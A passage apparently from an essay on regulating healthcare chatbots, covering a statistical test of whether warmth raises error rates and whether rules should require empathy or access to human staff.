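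questions. With that many, a model whose warmth does no damage has an 80 per cent chance of passing, and one whose errors rise by $m$ has only a 5 per cent chance. For an error rate of 10 per cent and a margin of 2 points, $n$ is about 2,800, which software can answer in an afternoon. The company could cheat by supplying a bad plain version for comparison, so the regulator should also cap the error rate itself.

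This rule wouldn't make any chatbot kinder. A company could comply by removing its chatbot's warmth, so someone who thinks patients are owed courtesy would also want a rule requiring chatbots to acknowledge distress.

A guarantee of access to a human depends on steps 1 and 2 only if its purpose is to improve patients' health through human empathy. People can support it for the sake of safety or dignity without relying on either step. Whatever its purpose, the regulator would have to count the staff on the rota and also ask the patients who called on Friday evening whether anyone had listened and what had happened next.
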